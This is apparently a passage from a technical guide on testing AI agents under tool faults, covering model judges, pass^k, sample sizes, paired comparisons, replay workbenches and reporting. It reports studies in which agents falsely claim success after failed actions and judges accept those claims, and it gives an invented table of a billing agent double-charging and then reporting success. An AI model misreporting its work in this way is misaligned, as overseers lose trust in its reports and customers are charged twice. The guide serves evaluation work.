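In ToolFailBench, Soni counts it as a failure when a model distrusts a surprising result, but tests that inject wrong values often reward that distrust. Clean runs with unusual but true values, such as a $9,000 invoice to a customer who normally owes $80, would show whether an agent that catches false values simply distrusts anything unusual.

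### How far to trust a model as the judge

Reading thousands of final messages by hand is slow, so most of these studies used language models as judges. The RetryRealistic team tested two judges on the same 216 runs. They agreed on the exact type of behaviour, such as a retry loop or drifting from the goal, in 67% of runs, and on the three outcomes in 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

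κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for the types of behaviour and 0.91 for the outcomes. Agreement on outcomes was higher partly because the judges had only three categories to tell apart, rather than a longer list, and partly because they had a known answer to compare with.

A model judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations and had a model judge each one twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations that human annotators had examined, the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that wasn't eligible. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given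 to read. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

A simple rule also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. The rule had an advantage because whether to expect a change came from the benchmark's answer key, but a tester who writes the tasks has that information too.

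*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) suggests that such mistakes happen because judges tend to accept confident closing messages as true. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged customer-service transcripts in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely claimed success. Given a random transcript of each kind, even the best combination of judge and prompt would pick out the false success only 64% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. When the judges compared a false success with an honest failure, they rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs. A suite that relied on such judges would reward agents for falsely claiming success. Newer models may do better, but they would still be inferring the state of a database from a conversation.

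Judges are also poor at finding where a run went wrong. In SSCBench, the best automatic methods were fairly good at identifying whether an agent had relied on the false value, but they found the exact step where it first did so in only about half the runs. One of these methods also flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had encountered the fault but not relied on it.

It is safest to use code to establish what happened and a model only to decide what the final message claims. The model should receive the ground truth and the tool descriptions. A person should check a sample from each outcome, because the model can grade a rare outcome badly without affecting overall agreement much.

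A structured final report further reduces the need for a judge. LIMBO's agents end each run by calling a tool that records a status and a list of uncertain operations, so Li could use a program to compare their claims with the effect ledger. Sethi and colleagues had the model begin each answer with a line that marked the retrieval as OK or FAILED. This made the answers easy to check and cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. However, every tool reply in that experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have looked perfect. Testers who want such a line should also try it on runs without faults, and add it to the test only if the production system will also use it, since it changes the behaviour they are trying to measure.

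## Running the suite, finding causes and testing fixes

Testers should decide what counts as an acceptable result before they run anything, because it is tempting to lower the bar once the scores are in. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting such minimums before the first run. The work then has three stages:

1. **Clean runs.** The agent does every task without faults. If it often fails a task here, the tester repairs or removes the task, since a failure with a fault would say little about the fault.
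2. **Faulted runs.** The agent does the same tasks with the same seeds, and the injector adds the faults.
3. **Sorting.** Before anyone looks at the scores, the tester uses the logs to sort the faulted runs.

| What the log shows | How to count the run |
| --- | --- |
| The fault fired | In the main result |
| The agent never made the call that the fault was waiting for | In the main result, with a second result that leaves such runs out |
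| The agent ran out of time or steps | As a failure |
| The test equipment failed, for example because the simulated payment service crashed | Run it again, and report how often this happened |

Li followed similar rules in LIMBO. When the connection to a model still failed after eight attempts, Li excluded the run and repeated it. Dropping such runs without repeating them is risky because long runs have more time to hit a crash and may also be the hardest.

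### Success on every run

A billing agent that works 90% of the time will fail about three times a month if it runs every night. The measure pass^k accounts for such occasional failures by giving the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. The customer-service test τ-bench introduced it in 2024. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

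If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

| Successes in 10 runs | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 47% | 17% | 0% |
| 8 | 62% | 33% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

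*AgentWorld* (2026) uses the 2.2% as an example and interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is actually 0.8^8, or 17%. The estimate is right on average, but one more success would have raised it from 2.2% to 20%. Testers should therefore choose a k well below the number of runs, such as pass^4 from 20 runs.

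For a whole suite, testers should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time. Its average success rate is 75%, and 0.75^4 is 32%, but its average pass^4 is 53%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that differences in success rate between tasks can only raise the average pass^k above the average success rate to the power k, and suggests treating a large gap between the two as a sign that the runs are not independent.

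The measure is in regular use in 2026. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports it for ten runs on each of 500 tasks, and criticizes the many papers that still give only an average success rate, often from a single run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. This sorting is useful in a fault suite because an agent that never handles a late charge needs a different fix from one that handles it half the time.

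Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in the five business scenarios, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

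### How many runs to make

Repeated runs of one task tell a tester less than the same number of runs on different tasks. Li corrects for this with an effective sample size:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks. If ρ is 1, every run of a task ends the same way, so repeating it adds no information.

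With 24 tasks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 240 runs give as much information as 240 / 3.7, or about 65, independent runs. The table shows other ways to allocate 240 runs.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective runs | 95% margin around a pass rate of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | ±6 points |
| 48 | 5 | 109 | ±9 points |
| 24 | 10 | 65 | ±12 points |
| 12 | 20 | 36 | ±16 points |

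More repeats can't make up for too few tasks. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, 24 tasks never give more precision than 80 independent runs (24 / 0.3), however many times the agent repeats each task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of very different difficulty with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct figure was 7.3.

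The correction applies when testers want to generalise to tasks outside the suite. If they only want to know how often the agent passes these 24 tasks, more repeats keep making the estimate more precise. A company usually wants to generalise, since real invoices will differ from those in the test. It also needs several runs per task to calculate pass^k, so 48 tasks with five runs each is a sensible use of 240 runs.

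Clustering also weakens the evidence from tests that find no failures. A company might require 300 runs with a lost reply and no double charge. If those are ten runs on each of 30 tasks, and double charges cluster with the same correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much evidence as about 81 independent runs. The upper bound on the double-charge rate is then nearly 4% instead of 1%.

In Li's tests, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of writes that landed late (95% interval 13% to 42%), and GPT-6 Sol duplicated 46% (95% interval 30% to 63%). The intervals overlap. Li made more than 25,000 runs in total, but they came from only 12 task templates.

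### Comparing two agents

Two agents that face the same tasks and faults can be compared more precisely than their separate scores suggest. Suppose agents A and B each do 100 tasks once:

| | B passes | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passes | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

Agent A passes 60 tasks and agent B passes 50. They get the same result on 80 tasks, which don't help show which agent is better, so the comparison depends on the other 20. A passes 15 of those and B passes 5. If the agents were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 4.1% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which Li also used. If we ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, a gap this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

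When each task is run several times, testers should compare the agents' success counts task by task, because ten runs of one task are not ten separate pieces of evidence. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight. Making many comparisons requires a stricter threshold. Ten independent comparisons of equally good agents, each at the usual 5% level, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false winner.

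Comparing results task by task can also reveal losses that don't show in the average. In the Qwen experiment, training raised the average success rate on banking tasks by 14.5 points, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines will be due to chance, and the tester can rerun the tasks with the largest declines to find out which.

### Changing one thing at a time

To trace a failure to its cause, a tester changes one part of the system, keeps everything else fixed and repeats the runs. Suppose the billing agent often charges Birch twice when the reply to the charge gets lost, and the tester gets these results:

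| What changes | Double charges in 20 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 |
| The model | 18 |
| The harness, with automatic retries switched off | 2 |
| The tool contract, with an idempotency key on every charge | 0 |
| The fault, with the request lost instead of the reply | 0 |

The harness causes most of the double charges by repeating a charge that has already gone through. Changing the contract would also fix the problem, even though the contract didn't cause it, so finding the cause doesn't determine which one to change.

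The tester could wrongly conclude from the second row that the choice of model doesn't matter. With retries on, the harness repeats the charge before any model sees the timeout, so even a careful model can't check whether the first charge went through. The tester should also try the model swap with retries off.

In Li's results, turning on automatic retries in the harness shrank the gap between two models from 20 percentage points to 3. Without retries, GPT-6 Sol carried out the action exactly once in 79% of faulted runs, and the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash did so in 59%. With retries, the figures fell to 51% and 48%.

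### Whether the framework matters more than the model

Two studies seem to disagree about how much the harness matters. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that a framework's error handling matters more than the model's size, while Li concludes that the harness barely matters.

| | Iannillo and colleagues | Li |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harnesses | Three | Four |
| Models | Two sizes of one open-weight model | Four models from three companies in the harness experiment |
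| Faults | Mostly permanent, on any tool | One fault on one chosen write |
| Measure | Quality of the answer, as judged by a language model | Duplicate side effects in a hidden ledger |
| Result for the harness | Scores fell 4.3 points out of 10 in LangChain and about 0.9 and 0.8 points further in the other two | Duplicate rates between 26% and 30% |

Iannillo and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. One of the two extra drops was barely significant (p = 0.048) and the other wasn't significant (p = 0.074), before correcting for testing both. The number of faults also varied by harness, from an average of 1.8 per run in the OpenAI kit to 8.6 in MCPBench. That may matter less than it seems, since runs with more faults didn't score lower, and the OpenAI kit's scores fell almost as much as MCPBench's even though it had the fewest faults.

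LangChain's advantage may partly reflect how the judge scored answers, since tool faults barely lower the score of an agent that answers from memory. In 14 of its 150 runs with faults, the LangChain agent gave a plausible answer without proper support from the tools, and it did so just as often in runs without faults.

The comparison with model size is also weak. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from size, and it compared only two sizes of one model, so it provides little evidence about the difference between, say, a Claude and a Grok model.

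Li predicted that the harness would account for at least 10% of the explained variation in duplicates, but it accounted for almost none. This finding is also narrower than it sounds, because the harnesses all received the same preamble and Li restricted them to the test's tools where possible, which removed some of their usual differences. Yet the automatic retries that sharply lowered exactly-once success in LIMBO are a harness setting too. The harnesses Li tested evidently didn't resend timed-out writes, since they rarely caused duplicates after a lost reply.

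Duplicates therefore depended much more on the harness's retry rule than on which harness was used. It is still a hypothesis that frameworks matter more than models for answer quality under lasting faults. A small result from *AgentCheck* points the other way, because Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 of 120 cases in each of the two harnesses tried. The harness can still affect token use. For example, a LIMBO run took about 153,000 tokens in Codex CLI and 12,000 in the minimal harness.

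### Replaying a failure to test a fix

*AgentCheck* (July 2026) is a workbench for finding out whether a repair works. It runs a task up to three times:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and the workbench records every reply.
2. The agent starts again. The workbench replays the recorded replies but changes one of them, for example by turning it into a timeout. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.
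3. The developer adds a fix, and the agent faces the same changed reply again.

If the checks that failed in the second run pass in the third, the workbench reports the fix as confirmed.

The study tried several fixes on its weakest agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, which had passed 77 of the 120 cases when the best agent passed 105. These are the Llama agent's passes out of ten for five of the 12 fault types:

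| Fault | No fix | Retry | Check of the data's structure | Filter for hidden instructions | All fixes together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Retrying raised the success rate on timeouts from 30% to 100%. No fix helped with stale data, such as 2011 census data returned for a question about the current population. Stale data doesn't produce the error that triggers a retry. The study suggests that the harness would have to check dates itself.

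The success with timeouts comes partly from the design of the test. The workbench changes the reply to one call, so a second attempt gets the good reply. This is realistic for a dropped connection, but much less so for a denied permission, which would normally still apply a moment later. Retrying also raised the passes for denied permissions from 3 to 10.

The retry would also be dangerous for the billing agent. If the lost reply belonged to a charge that had gone through, retrying would charge Birch twice. Retries of this kind did a lot of damage in LIMBO. *AgentCheck* examines what the agent says and does after the changed reply, but it does not record side effects such as a second charge.

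Small gains in the table are weak evidence that a fix works, because the Llama agent's results changed between experiments even without a fix. It passed 77 cases in the main comparison and 72 in the experiment with fixes, and its passes on server errors fell from 8 to 5. Those passes then rose from 5 to 10 with the filter for hidden instructions switched on, though the filter has no obvious connection with server errors. The workbench's paper concludes that differences between runs are not noise, since 36 repeated cases gave identical results, but these changes cast doubt on that conclusion.

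A confirmed fix can also break something else, since the verdict covers only the checks that failed before. And as the paper says, it applies to one fault in one scenario. Before accepting a fix for the billing agent, a tester should run:

- the original fault again, at least 20 times
- the task without faults, to see whether the fix causes trouble of its own
- the same fault with a longer duration, so that one retry isn't enough
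- the matched case, with the reply lost instead of the request
- a few tasks that nobody looked at while designing the fix.

These runs need a simulated payment service that keeps track of charges, because recorded replies can contradict what the agent has done. For example, if the agent skips Cedar in the replay and then reads the ledger, the recording will still show $400 collected. A new call to the real service could charge a real card.

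### Matching the repair to the fault

The different results for timeouts and stale data suggest that an agent needs several kinds of repair and a way to choose between them. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* tests this idea. Its orchestrator, the part of the harness that directs a run, classifies each failure and picks a matching response. For example, it retries after a timeout, corrects rejected arguments, and fetches stale information again. It then verifies the result. The number of recovery attempts is limited.

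The study compared this with retrying every failure and with making a new plan after every failure. It used 100 simulated tasks, with 600 runs for each combination of method and limit. The table shows how many of each 600 failed.

| Recovery attempts allowed | Always retry | Always replan | Targeted recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88 | 71 | 36 |
| 2 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
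| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Targeted recovery helped most when the system had only one attempt. With five attempts, all three methods completed nearly every task. In a separate test, removing the classifier lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, and removing the targeted responses had the same effect. So the benefit came from choosing the right response, at least in this simulation.

However, the simulation favours the method because the orchestrator has a prepared response for each of the seven fault types the injector produces, and no language model takes part. In the test with a live model, all three methods finished all of their 30 runs, so that test was too easy to rank them.

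The simulated orchestrator recovered from stale information in every case, while no fix in *AgentCheck* made a difference to this fault. This is probably because the simulation treats stale information as a detectable fault and signals it to the orchestrator, whereas the agent in *AgentCheck* has to notice the old date without help. Once stale data is detected, fetching it again is often enough to fix the problem.

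The study also injected wrong values with nothing to signal the error. Without a verifier, the methods returned wrong answers in 13% to 18% of runs, while the orchestrator with a verifier returned no wrong answers. This result shows what a verifier could achieve if it recognised every wrong value, and a company would have to measure how often its own verifier does.

### Keeping the suite useful

Once a fix passes its tests, the tester should add the failure it repaired to the regression gate. The tester saves the task and the fault, including which call the fault hits, how long it lasts and the exact error text. Otherwise, a later change to the injector could make the test easier without anyone noticing.

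The gate needs a rule that tolerates some chance failures of the completion check. One option is to run each test 20 times and block the release if fewer than 17 runs pass. An agent that still passes 97% of the time will fail a given test in only 0.3% of releases, and will fail at least one of 20 tests in about 5%. If its pass rate on a test has dropped to 70%, that test will block the release 89% of the time. A double charge should block the release even if it happens once.

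The stress suite, by contrast, has to stay hard, and some of its faults will become too easy before others do. In *AgentCheck*, all five configurations passed every case with a renamed field and every case with a hidden instruction in a tool's reply, but only about half the cases across the four kinds of bad data were passed. Testers could move the first two groups to the gate and use the freed runs for harder versions of the bad-data cases. A reasonable time to do this is when the best agent passes more than about 85% of the cases for a fault, since each run then gives only half as much information as it would at a 50% pass rate.

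### Reporting without a headline score

Ratios and averages can reverse a ranking of agents. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to faults as the success rate with faults divided by the rate without them, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, and one that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, yet the second still finishes almost twice as many tasks when tools fail. A report should therefore give the success rates both with and without faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* avoids combining its measures into one score.

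For the billing agent, a report might look like this, with invented results:

| Fault in Birch's charge | Runs counted | Runs repeated after equipment failures | Correct runs | pass^4 | Runs with a double charge | False successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 0 | 19 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Request lost | 20 | 0 | 18 | 63% | 0 | 1 |
| Reply lost | 20 | 1 | 17 | 49% | 1 | 1 |
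| Charge lands 90 seconds late | 20 | 0 | 8 | 1% | 11 | 10 |

When a payment arrives late (last row), the agent double-charges more than half the time and nearly always reports success afterwards. The average over all four rows, 78% correct, obscures this failure.

Below the table, the report should list the versions of the model, harness and tools, the retry settings, the error messages, and the limits on steps, time and tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes its measured ability. An agent stopped after 15 calls may look unable to recover from a fault when it needed only one more call.
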